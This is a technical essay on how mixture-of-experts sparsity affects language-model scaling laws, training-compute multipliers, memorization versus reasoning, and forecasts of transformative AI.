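It would be a mistake to conclude that sparsity makes transformative AI harder to train. Researchers fitted the relationship between $P$ and data to dense networks, in which $P$ measured both capacity and computation. The formula gives no guidance on which of the two determines how much data a model needs. It also matters whether the brain comparison fixes the model's computation, as Cotra assumed, or its number of parameters, which would be natural for someone who sees the brain's synapses as the thing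 to match. For a sparsity ratio of 27 and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, the change in training compute is:

| | Data needs follow total parameters | Data needs follow active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation as the dense model | 14 times more | no change |
| Same total parameters as the dense model | 27 times less | about 380 times less |

Cotra's framing belongs in the top row. The top right cell seems closer to current practice than the top left, since developers choose token counts mainly by budget and active size. But Tian and colleagues' finding that the best MoE models train on more text than dense ones suggests that the right value is between the two. None of the cells accounts for the main benefit of sparsity, which is that a sparse model does better than a dense one with the same computation per token. A sparse model might therefore match the brain's abilities with less than $10^{16}$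 FLOP per second, so $F$ should come down. Because $C$ grows with $F^{1.8}$, halving $F$ would cut training compute by a factor of 3.5.

Cotra assigned about three quarters of her probability to scenarios that use a parameter count, $P$. One of them already departed from the usual ratio of computation to parameters. It set $P$ to the roughly 750 million bytes of information in the human genome but kept the brain's level of computation, which means far more computation per parameter than in any language model. So the framework could accommodate a different ratio, and MoE models require a lower one than usual. The scenarios based on a human lifetime of learning and on all of evolution, which together had about 15% of the probability, do not use $P$ to set the amount of data, so the ratio does not affect them.

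## How total and active parameters each affect performance

The Chinchilla formula uses a single parameter count to represent both a model's capacity and its arithmetic per token. A formula for sparse models needs both the total and active parameter counts, or one of them plus a measure of sparsity.

### A loss law with a term for sparsity

Abnar and colleagues, a team at Apple, trained MoE models at five compute budgets between $3 \times 10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP. At each budget they varied the total number of parameters and the share of experts that stay idle on each token, from 0 (a dense model) to 98%. They then fitted this formula to the losses:

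$$L = a/N^{\alpha} \;+\; b/D^{\beta} \;+\; c/(1-S)^{\lambda} \;+\; d/\left[(1-S)^{\delta}N^{\gamma}\right] \;+\; e$$

$N$ now counts total parameters, and $S$ is the share of idle experts, so $1-S$ is roughly the share of parameters that are active.

The first two terms are the size and data penalties from the Chinchilla formula, with new values for size ($a = 16{,}612$, $\alpha = 0.596$) and data ($b = 5{,}456$, $\beta = 0.395$).

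The third term depends only on sparsity. Its fitted exponent $\lambda$ is −0.167, so the term equals $0.46\,(1-S)^{0.167}$ and shrinks as the share of inactive experts grows.

The fourth term has the opposite effect. Its exponents are almost equal ($\delta = 0.1603$, $\gamma = 0.1595$), so it is close to $17.26$ divided by $[(1-S)N]^{0.16}$. Since $(1-S)N$ is roughly the number of active parameters, this term penalizes doing little computation per token. The constant $e$ is 0.94.

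The table applies the formula to a budget of $10^{20}$ FLOP. It treats $(1-S)N$ as the exact number of active parameters. For each sparsity level, it uses the total parameter count with the lowest predicted loss.

| | Dense | 90% of experts idle | 98% of experts idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.64 billion | 4.0 billion | 17 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.64 billion | 0.40 billion | 0.34 billion |
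| Total-size penalty, $a/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.093 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| Data penalty, $b/D^{\beta}$ | 0.415 | 0.343 | 0.324 |
| Sparsity term | 0.460 | 0.313 | 0.240 |
| Active-size penalty | 0.680 | 0.736 | 0.754 |
| Constant | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| **Predicted loss** | 2.59 | 2.36 | 2.27 |

These columns reproduce the three main findings of Abnar and colleagues, that at fixed compute the best model has more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss as sparsity rises. The researchers reached these findings without the formula, both by fitting a smooth surface to the losses at each budget and by fitting separate curves for each level of sparsity. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study from Amazon, found the same three trends in its own training runs.

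The formula is less reliable than the trends. The researchers left the models with 98% idle experts out of the fit to test whether the formula could predict their loss. It explained 99% of the variation in loss among the fitted models, but only 68% among those held out. Kimi K3 leaves just over 98% of its routed experts idle, so today's sparsest models are at the edge of the sparsity range the experiments covered. They are also far outside the compute range, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly 10,000 times the largest compute budget in the experiments.

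The third term doesn't shrink as models and datasets grow, so the formula implies that a dense model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text would still have a loss of 1.40, while an equally unlimited sparse model would have a lower loss. That is hard to believe, because a large enough dense network could imitate any sparse one. The term probably approximates an effect that does depend on size or data but looks constant over the range tested.

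Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, avoided this problem with a different formula, which they fitted to more than 280 training runs with up to 5 billion total parameters:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{active}^{\,p}} + \frac{B}{D^{\,q}} + c$$

When the number of experts is fixed and one runs on each token, this formula is a Chinchilla formula in active parameters and tokens. Changing the number of experts changes both the size of the two penalties and how quickly they fall. $A$ and $B$ are each proportional to a power of an adjusted count of the experts, and $p$ and $q$ change linearly with the logarithm of that count. The constant $c$ is the same for dense and sparse models because it represents the unpredictability of the text. The 30 runs with the lowest losses were held out, and the formula's typical error on them was 0.004.

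The two formulas agree on the three trends. In the second formula, going from a dense model to 32 experts at $10^{21}$ FLOP halves the best number of active parameters, from 5.7 to 2.85 billion. Far beyond the tested range, the Apple formula gives sparse models a permanent advantage, while in the other formula all models approach the same limit.

### The best sparsity depends on what is limited

If memory is not a constraint, more sparsity keeps helping. Abnar and colleagues found that the best loss kept falling as sparsity increased, at every compute budget they tested. But the best models in the table above grow from 0.64 billion to 17 billion parameters, and a developer may not have enough memory for the largest.

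With both compute and total parameters fixed, an intermediate level of sparsity gives the lowest loss. For a model with 1 billion total parameters and a budget of $10^{20}$ FLOP, the Apple formula predicts a loss of 2.60 if the model is dense, 2.44 if 87% of its experts are idle, and 2.54 if 98% are idle, which would leave only about 20 million parameters active. Some sparsity helps because each token takes less compute, so the model can train on more tokens. Past a certain point, the model uses so little compute per token that the extra tokens no longer make up for it.

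The exact optimum is uncertain because the researchers fitted their formula to models of compute-optimal size, and the model in this example is not that size. For models below about 500 million parameters, the best sparsity on their measured surfaces is zero for most compute budgets. But for a model with 500 million parameters at $10^{20}$ FLOP, the formula predicts that the best sparsity would leave about three quarters of the experts idle.

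The best sparsity also depends on the compute budget. At a fixed total size, the paper's formula gives a lower best sparsity as the budget grows. For the same model with 1 billion parameters, ten times the compute lowers the best share of idle experts from 87% to 62%. A model of fixed size gains less and less from additional text, so with a large budget it makes more sense to spend more compute on each token. The paper's analysis of the fitted surfaces agrees with the formula, but its discussion section states that the best sparsity rises with the budget.

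Ludziejewski and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked for the number of experts that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of memory. In their table, one expert means a dense model. They assume two bytes per parameter and set aside some memory for the text being processed.

| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 16 experts | 32 or more | 32 or more |
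| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

An MoE model is often better than a dense model with the same total size and training compute, as the table shows. Many people had assumed that dense models make better use of memory, because a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The researchers tested this directly with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. The versions with two and four experts did 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token than the dense one, so the same compute covered about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model was trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal. They propose a rule of thumb that an MoE model with E experts, where E is at most eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on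 E times as many tokens.

In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. At equal total size and compute, the best MoE models beat dense ones, even when the additional tokens came from repeated passes over the same text. The advantage therefore does not seem to require more unique text. The best share of active parameters was about 20% at both sizes, a sparsity ratio of 5.

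Li and colleagues say this constant 20% conflicts with the results of Abnar and colleagues at Apple, where the best share of running experts changes with model size. They suspect that the Apple team's larger models were undertrained. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Li's team increased compute along with model size, and in the Apple results these two changes shift the best share in opposite directions. For the model sizes and approximate budgets Li's team used, the Apple formula puts the best share at 21% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. For the larger model, it predicts a loss only 0.005 higher at 20% than at 13%, a difference that would be hard to detect.

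A sparsity ratio of 5 is far below the ratios of 20 to 34 in most recent large models. Their developers presumably have enough memory that total size constrains them less.

### Which count predicts loss better

In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) trained MoE models with about 30 million to 3 billion total parameters. They measured how much of the variation in loss the total and active parameter counts each explain. This share is called $R^2$, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

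| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.641 |
| Total parameters | 0.926 |
| Total and active parameters | 0.979 |
| Total parameters and the ratio of all experts to running experts | 0.983 |

Total parameters were clearly the better single predictor in this sample. But $R^2$ depends on how much a quantity varies in the sample as well as on how strongly it affects the loss. The researchers combined seven sizes of the network's core with nine expert settings, which ranged from 2 active experts out of 32 to 16 out of 256. For a given core, the total count varied sevenfold across these settings and the active count less than threefold, so differences in active parameters could explain less of the variation in loss. The ranking could easily reverse among models with similar total sizes but very different active sizes. In dense models the two counts are identical and would predict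 equally well, but the sample included no dense models.

All the models also trained on 9 billion tokens, so those with more active parameters used more compute, and the sparser ones were not trained on more text with the compute they saved. A forecaster who starts from a fixed compute budget has to trade active parameters against training tokens.

The fitted exponents show the size of each effect better than $R^2$ does. In this study, doubling total parameters lowers the loss by 3.5% with the ratio of total to active experts held fixed, while doubling that ratio raises the loss by 1.3% with total parameters held fixed. The total count therefore matters more than the active share, and adding idle experts is worthwhile if memory allows. For example, going from 128 to 256 experts with the same core and two experts active lowers the loss by about 2%.

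Liew and colleagues recommend using as little sparsity as the limits on total and active size allow, which sounds like the opposite of what the Apple team found. Both can be right, since they held different things fixed:

| Held fixed | Best sparsity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As high as possible | Abnar and colleagues |
| Training compute and total parameters | Intermediate | Abnar and colleagues, Ludziejewski and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
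| Training tokens and total parameters | As low as possible | Liew and colleagues |
| Training tokens and active parameters | As high as possible | Liew and colleagues |

In the third row, there is no penalty for extra computation per token, so more of it is better. For a forecast based on compute, the first row applies if developers can make models as large as they like, and the second applies if hardware limits total size.

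### Memorization and reasoning

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. A sparse model can store a lot relative to how much it computes, so it might do better at recalling facts than at solving problems that take several steps.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, tested this with two artificial tasks. In the first, a model had to memorize a phone book of up to 3 million invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn with over 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, almost regardless of how many were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model ten times that size. The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Adding experts barely helped here, and accuracy depended on the number of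 active parameters.

The researchers also proved a limit of this kind for a simple case, in which a one-layer transformer has to decide whether a network contains a two-step path from A to B. This means checking whether any point has links to both. Attention has to pack everything relevant about those links into one vector before any expert processes it, so the vector's width has to grow almost in proportion to the number of points. Adding experts doesn't make the vector wider. At the same total size, an MoE model is narrower than a dense one, so with enough experts it fails on networks that the dense model can handle.

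In theory, sparse models can memorize as much as dense models with fewer active parameters. To learn arbitrary labels for $n$ random examples, a dense model needs on the order of $n$ parameters and uses all of them on every input. An MoE model also needs about $n$ parameters in total, but the number it activates per input can grow with only the square root of $n$, because the router can send each example to the expert that stores its label.

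The proof about paths covers a single layer that answers in one step, but real models have dozens of layers. The researchers therefore also trained language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens. MoE models performed about as well as dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but worse on common sense and mathematics. These results show that idle parameters can replace active ones for recalling facts but not fully for reasoning. However, the MoE models used much less compute to train on the same number of tokens, so the results do not show that a developer with a fixed compute budget would get better reasoning from a dense model.

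Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts eventually made reasoning worse. They trained models of three widths on 125 billion tokens each, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Adding experts always lowered the training loss and steadily improved results on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even as the training loss continued to improve. Results on two programming tests followed the same pattern in models trained on code.

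The decline began later in models with more active parameters. It also depended on the amount of training text per parameter. Results on mathematics peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this dataset. Above that size, each expert may be trained on too little text to learn to reason well. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that ran more experts did better on reasoning.

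Most large MoE models have stayed above that threshold. Of the eleven with known token counts in the previous section's table, nine trained on at least 20 tokens per total parameter, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 21 and Qwen3 with 153. The exceptions were Kimi K2, with 15, and GLaM, with 0.5. Kimi K3 would have needed 56 trillion tokens to reach 20. The threshold comes from small models, though, and may well differ for large ones.

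Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more training data could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too. The kind of text seems to matter as much as the amount. When they trained one of their models on 1 trillion tokens, mostly of general web text, its TriviaQA score rose from 28% to 54%, but its GSM8K score rose only from 32% to 36%.

Sparse models compare more favorably at equal compute. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), MoE models with 0.3 billion active parameters outperformed a dense model with 1 billion, both overall and on reasoning, when each had a budget of $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The smaller active size allows roughly three times as many tokens for the same compute, so part of the decline in the previous experiment probably comes from giving every model the same text. K2-Horizon's smaller MoE model came close to its dense counterpart's performance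 on the same text, but with far more text per parameter.

### Does the same loss mean the same ability?

Forecasters use loss to predict ability, so for them the more important comparison is between models with equal loss. The three studies that made this comparison got somewhat different results:

| | Recalling facts | Tasks that need more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Same | Sparser models worse (reading comprehension) |
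| Jelassi and colleagues | MoE models better | Same (common sense, mathematics) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Same | Sparser models worse (mathematics) |

The studies disagree about whether sparse models reason worse than dense models with the same loss, but all three found that sparse models are better at recall relative to reasoning. The disagreement may come partly from the text used to measure loss. If that text is full of facts, a sparse model can reach a given loss mainly through memory, and so can reason worse than a dense model with the same loss. If the text contains fewer facts, the sparse model has to rely more on other abilities to reach that loss.

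The categories are also imprecise. Jelassi and colleagues count common sense tests as reasoning, but in the Apple team's results, scores on such tests followed the same pattern as scores on factual ones. The Apple team's reading comprehension tests, such as SQuAD, include the passage needed to answer each question, so stored facts help less.

A forecast that uses data from dense models to predict ability from loss will therefore be roughly right or slightly too low for an MoE model's knowledge, but may be too high for its reasoning. None of these studies gives a correction that would apply to a model with a trillion parameters. If sparsity lowers the loss enough at the same compute, the sparse model may still reason better than the dense one, even though it reasons worse than a dense model with the same loss.

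### Restoring computation at run time

A sparse model may make up for doing little computation per token by writing out its reasoning, since it runs its active parameters again for each token. A model with a third as many active parameters as another can write about three times as many tokens with the same amount of computation, and each step can build on earlier ones. Different steps may also use different experts, so a longer answer can draw on more of the model's total parameters.

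In a follow-up test, Abnar and colleagues evaluated Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K. The dense models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the one MoE model had 2.7 billion active parameters. They controlled the length of the models' answers by showing them worked examples that ranged from a few words to about 70. Longer answers raised accuracy in every model. The largest dense model improved from 20% to 70%, and the smallest from 1% to 5%. The MoE model gained more accuracy per additional word than expected from the trend among dense models, given its number of active parameters.

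That result supports the idea only weakly, partly because it comes from a single MoE model. The larger dense models also gained more per word than the smaller ones, so the gain seems to increase with a model's general ability. The MoE model stores about five times as many parameters as it uses, which probably makes it more capable than a dense model with 2.7 billion parameters. That alone might explain its larger gain, without any special benefit from restored computation. A better test would compare sparse and dense models that start with the same loss.

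Nakamura and colleagues tried other ways to improve reasoning after pretraining. They had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. They also trained the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. Both methods raised accuracy, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. More attempts per problem made this drop in accuracy smaller in models that ran eight experts per token and steeper in models that ran two. Running more experts than the model had used in training brought no lasting gain.

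Voting among 128 answers differs from reasoning for longer because each attempt starts from the beginning and cannot use the results of another. A problem that requires more steps than the model can manage in one attempt therefore remains unsolved. The experiment rules out one way of using more computation but is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. The reinforcement learning result is more relevant because such training can teach a model to reason better in writing. But the run lasted only 105 training steps and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, far less than developers of current reasoning models use.

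Another way to add computation is looping, which passes each token through the same layers several times without adding parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* reports that looping let models match the reasoning of models with about twice as many total parameters. This supports the view that sparse models lack computation on reasoning tasks, and that they can regain it without becoming dense. However, they then lose part of their saving in arithmetic per token whenever the task is hard. Forecasters comparing sparse and dense models on reasoning should therefore count the computation used for the whole answer, including every token the model writes to reach it.

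## How much training compute sparsity saves, and whether the saving grows with scale

A sparse model usually reaches a lower loss than a dense model trained with the same compute. To use that advantage in a forecast, researchers express it as a compute multiplier, which is the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the training compute a sparse model needs. If a sparse model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP matches the loss of a dense model trained with $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the multiplier is 7, and the sparse run has an effective compute of $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

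For a long-range forecast, how the multiplier changes with scale can matter more than its size today. Suppose the loss of dense models falls with compute as

$$L = e + kC^{-\kappa}$$

If the multiplier $m$ is the same at every budget, sparsity replaces $C$ with $mC$. The curve shifts once, when developers switch to sparse models, and a tenfold increase in compute then has the same effect as before. If the multiplier grows with compute, for example as $m = m_0C^{\delta}$, the loss falls as $C^{-\kappa(1+\delta)}$ instead. The curve is then steeper, and each further tenfold increase in compute has the effect of a more than tenfold increase for dense models.

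Researchers disagree about whether sparsity's training compute multiplier shrinks with scale, stays at about 2, or is already large and still growing. They disagree partly because they compare different kinds of MoE model, or models trained for different lengths of time.

### The predicted crossover

The case for a shrinking multiplier comes from Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. This team, mostly at DeepMind, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer, one of which ran on each token. They fitted a law whose core is

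$$\log L = a\log N + b\log E + c\,\log N\,\log E + d$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters each token uses and $E$ is the number of experts. Adding experts changes the log of the loss at a rate of $b + c\log N$. Since $b$ is negative and $c$ is positive, adding experts helps small models most, and the benefit shrinks to zero as $N$ grows to $10^{-b/c}$. The full version also limits the benefit of very large $E$.

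That crossover is at 937 billion active parameters for the best of the three routing methods Clark and colleagues tried, 85 billion for a router trained by reinforcement learning, and 83 billion for a fixed rule that assigns experts by token. Because only active parameters count, a sparse model is further from the crossover than its total size suggests. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, is past the two lower crossovers but well short of the highest. Clark and colleagues recommended routing for every model size they had tested.

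The fitted values also give a compute multiplier. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so a sparse model that matches a dense one with three times its active parameters cuts training compute by a factor of three. With 64 experts and the best routing method, the multiplier for a model with $N$ active parameters is roughly $(937\text{ billion}/N)^{0.166}$. That is 6.7 at 10 million active parameters, 3.1 at 1 billion and 1.5 at 100 billion.

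Extrapolating this trend is unreliable because every model in the main experiments trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. The largest models had 1.3 billion active parameters, so they got about 100 tokens per active parameter. A model at the crossover of 937 billion would get 0.14, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's ratio, and no developer with the compute for such a model would train it on so little text.

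Sparse models gain more from additional text than dense models do. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) fitted separate laws to the two kinds of model. They found that the part of the loss caused by limited data falls faster in sparse models, as $D^{-0.147}$ rather than $D^{-0.127}$, where $D$ is the amount of training text. The sparse models' lead therefore grows with scale when each model gets its best amount of text. If the amount of text stays fixed while models grow, both kinds end up badly undertrained and dense models eventually perform better. Tian and colleagues gave much the same explanation a year later.

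The 2022 study already showed signs of this. Clark and colleagues trained some of their smallest models on four times as much text, which lowered the dense model's loss by 0.05 and the 512-expert version's by 0.07. They expected the crossover to move up with more training tokens, and warned that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier MoE scaling laws, and theirs is the only one without a term for data.

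So the crossover is a poor guide to models trained on plenty of text. It could become relevant again if developers ran short of text while compute kept growing, because their training runs would more closely resemble Clark's.

### Two estimates of a growing multiplier

Krajewski and colleagues put the multiplier at 20 for a budget of $10^{20}$ FLOP and above 40 for budgets past $10^{25}$. Each expert layer in their models has about 64 times as many parameters as a token uses. Doubling over that range means growing by only about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, so the estimate is striking mainly for its starting level.

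That level is probably too high. The largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion total parameters, which at this sparsity means fewer than 100 million active ones. With at most 130 billion training tokens, no run at this sparsity can have used much more than $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. A multiplier of 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP also requires extrapolating a dense model's performance to $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The predictions become hard to believe at large scale. For a sparse model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, they give a loss of 1.37, well below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted as the limit for an ideal predictor. The two losses are only loosely comparable because the text and tokens differ, but the gap is large.

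The more careful estimate is from Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, who call the compute multiplier "efficiency leverage". They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. Before comparing designs, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size separately for dense and sparse models, at budgets between $3 \times 10^{17}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. At large budgets, sparse models did best with much bigger batches than dense models, since each expert learns from only part of a batch. Using the same settings for both can therefore bias a comparison against one of them.

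They then changed one feature of the design at a time. With computation per token held fixed, they varied the share of experts that run on each token from 100% down to 0.8%, and the lowest share gave the lowest loss at every budget. Making experts smaller and more numerous helped up to a point and then hurt. Shared experts and the placement of dense layers made little difference. The resulting formula for the multiplier is

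$$EL = \hat{A}^{\;a \,+\, d\log C \,+\, \gamma(\log G)^2 \,+\, \beta\log G}$$

$\hat{A}$ is the share of experts that run plus a constant, 0.0163, which limits the gain from extreme sparsity. The granularity $G$ is twice the width of the model divided by the width of one expert, so a higher $G$ means smaller experts. The fitted values are $a = 1.23$, $d = -0.0761$, $\gamma = 0.0167$ and $\beta = -0.117$. The exponent becomes more negative as $C$ grows, and because $\hat{A}$ is below one for a sparse model, a more negative exponent gives a larger multiplier.

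For a model that runs 3.1% of its experts, has a granularity of 12, and is trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP, $\hat{A} = 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473$. The first two terms of the exponent are $1.23 - 0.0761 \times 22 = -0.444$, and the granularity terms add $-0.205$, for a total of $-0.649$. The multiplier is therefore $0.0473^{-0.649}$, or 7.2.

The paper doesn't specify the bases of its logarithms, so this calculation uses base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity. Two results support this choice: the calculation reproduces the paper's estimate of just over 7 for this design and budget, and it gives a best granularity of about 11, close to the 12 or so found in the experiments. The other multipliers in the table are new calculations from the same coefficients. The right-hand column is for a coarser design that runs a quarter of its experts.

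| Training compute | 3.1% of experts run, granularity 12 | 25% of experts run, granularity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 12 | 2.5 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 18 | 3.1 |
| Growth per tenfold compute | × 1.26 | × 1.11 |

For the sparser design, a tenfold increase in training compute raises effective compute by a factor of 12.6. This corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.10, which makes the loss curve 10% steeper. Over a millionfold increase in training compute, even this modest change in slope quadruples the multiplier.

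The fits stop near $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so the last row extrapolates them by a factor of more than 300,000. Within the range of their experiments, the researchers fitted the formula to multipliers below 6, and it predicted the higher ones well. That is little evidence for how it performs at budgets thousands of times larger.

To explain why Krajewski's team had found much larger savings, Tian and colleagues pointed to that team's sparser models, different definition of granularity and use of the same training settings throughout. Their own formula suggests that the first two account for little of the difference. For a model that runs one expert in 64, with Krajewski's best granularity at that scale converted to Tian's definition, the formula gives a multiplier of about 5.5 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, still far below 20. The training settings and the extrapolation of the dense curve are therefore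 likelier causes.

### A test at a larger scale

To test the formula, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model on the same 1 trillion tokens. The sparse model has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active, and runs 3.4% of its experts on each token. The dense model has 6.1 billion parameters. By the active-parameter rule, the sparse run took about $5.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and the dense run took about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$, or 7.1 times as much.

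If the two models had reached the same loss, the multiplier would be 7.1. According to the paper's introduction, the sparse model finished with the lower loss, but the detailed results describe it as nearly matching the dense one, with a difference of about 0.01. If the dense model was ahead by that much, the Chinchilla formula implies it could have matched the sparse model with almost 20% less compute, which would lower the measured multiplier to about 6. The efficiency formula gives 6.5 for this design and budget, so the test supports the formula either way.

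The sparse model averaged slightly higher across the benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0, but the gaps on some individual benchmarks were much larger. It scored 52 against 35 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, but 36 against 48 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A multiplier calculated from loss would not have predicted either result.

Giving both models the same text does less harm here than the similar mistake that undermined Clark's extrapolation, because neither model was undertrained. According to the team's own fits for the best amount of text, the dense model had about three times as much as it needed and the sparse one about four times as much.

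The test is better evidence for the size of the multiplier than for its growth. It used 17 times more compute than the largest budget in the fits. If the multiplier had stopped growing at that budget, it would have stayed at 4.9 for this design. A measured value of 6 or 7 favors continued growth, but the difference between 4.9 and 6 changes the loss by only about 0.01 at this scale, which is too little for one pair of training runs to settle the question reliably. A second pair at $10^{23}$ FLOP or more would be much more informative, since the formula predicts a multiplier of about 9 there.

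### What a gap in loss is worth

A sparse model's compute multiplier can grow with scale even if its lead in loss does not. The loss of dense models falls more slowly as compute rises, so a dense model needs a larger multiple of the compute to close the same gap. Under the Chinchilla formula, a constant lead of 0.05 would correspond to a multiplier of 1.4 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 5.3 at $10^{24}$.

The same effect appears in the loss law that Abnar and colleagues fitted. The table compares the best dense model with the best sparse model that leaves 90% of its experts idle, at two compute budgets within the range of their experiments.

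| | $10^{20}$ FLOP | $10^{21}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, dense | 2.588 | 2.275 |
| Loss, 90% of experts idle | 2.364 | 2.095 |
| Gap | 0.224 | 0.180 |
| Compute multiplier | 4.7 | 6.2 |

The gap shrinks by a fifth, to 0.180 at $10^{21}$ FLOP, while the multiplier rises by about a third. The multiplier would have stayed at 4.7 if the gap had shrunk to about 0.155, so a difference of only about 0.025 in the gap separates a constant saving from a growing one. A reader who sees two roughly parallel loss curves could easily conclude that the benefit of sparsity is constant, even though the compute saving is growing.

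The growth in this table is also uncertain because the formula holds the term that depends only on sparsity constant with scale. That term accounts for most of the gap at $10^{21}$ FLOP (0.147 of the 0.180). If it slowly declines instead, the multiplier grows more slowly than the formula implies, or not at all.

The multipliers in the table may also be too high. One reading of the charts in the same paper's appendix gives a multiplier of about 3 at a sparsity ratio of 8 and about 6 at a ratio of 30. Both points lie on the curve $m = r^{0.53}$, where $m$ is the multiplier and $r$ is the sparsity ratio, so the multiplier is close to the square root of the ratio. At a ratio of 10, the curve gives 3.4, which is less than either value in the table.

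The square-root rule of thumb gives a multiplier of about 2 for Mixtral, which has a ratio of 3.6, and between 5 and 6 for Kimi K3, which has a ratio of 27. The multiplier can rise because the same design works better with more compute, or because developers switch to sparser designs. A chart of frontier models would mix these two effects together, but the rule separates them. From Mixtral to Kimi K3, the switch to sparser designs alone nearly triples the multiplier, and this effect stops when sparsity stops rising.

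Theory gives no reason to count on the first kind of growth, though it doesn't rule it out. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived an upper bound on the error of a simplified MoE model. The bound falls with active parameters and data at the same rates as for a dense network, and routing adds a term that rises only with the logarithm of the number of experts. On this account, sparsity might shift the curve without making it steeper. But the bound limits only how badly a model can do. Zoubeirou a Mayaki allows that specialized experts can do better than the bound, and specialization is the usual explanation for why MoE models work so well.

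### Sparsity's share of algorithmic progress

Researchers use the same kind of multiplier to measure progress in algorithms as a whole. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate both this kind of trend and the growth in actual compute.

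Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that total to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without various improvements, such as newer activation functions and optimizers, and most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, four changes should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.6, but they cut it by a factor of only 1.3.

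The large gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, with transformers, and its size depended on scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending both curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives the first row of this table:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Grows with compute? |
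|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other changes, including MoE | 2.6 | Assumed constant |
| **All together** | about 3,360 | |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms came from one old invention becoming more valuable as training runs grew. The total is very uncertain because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to nearly 36,000. Their ICML 2026 abstract had given a total of 6,930, about twice the later figure.

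Mixture of experts accounts for most of the third row, with an assumed factor of 2, and the four overlapping changes account for the rest. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it because routing is hard to get working in very small models. They took the 2 from earlier comparisons. One of these, by Li's team, compared models with equal total parameters, which removes much of a sparse model's advantage. Gundlach's team presents the figure as provisional and notes that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts may give gains that grow with compute.

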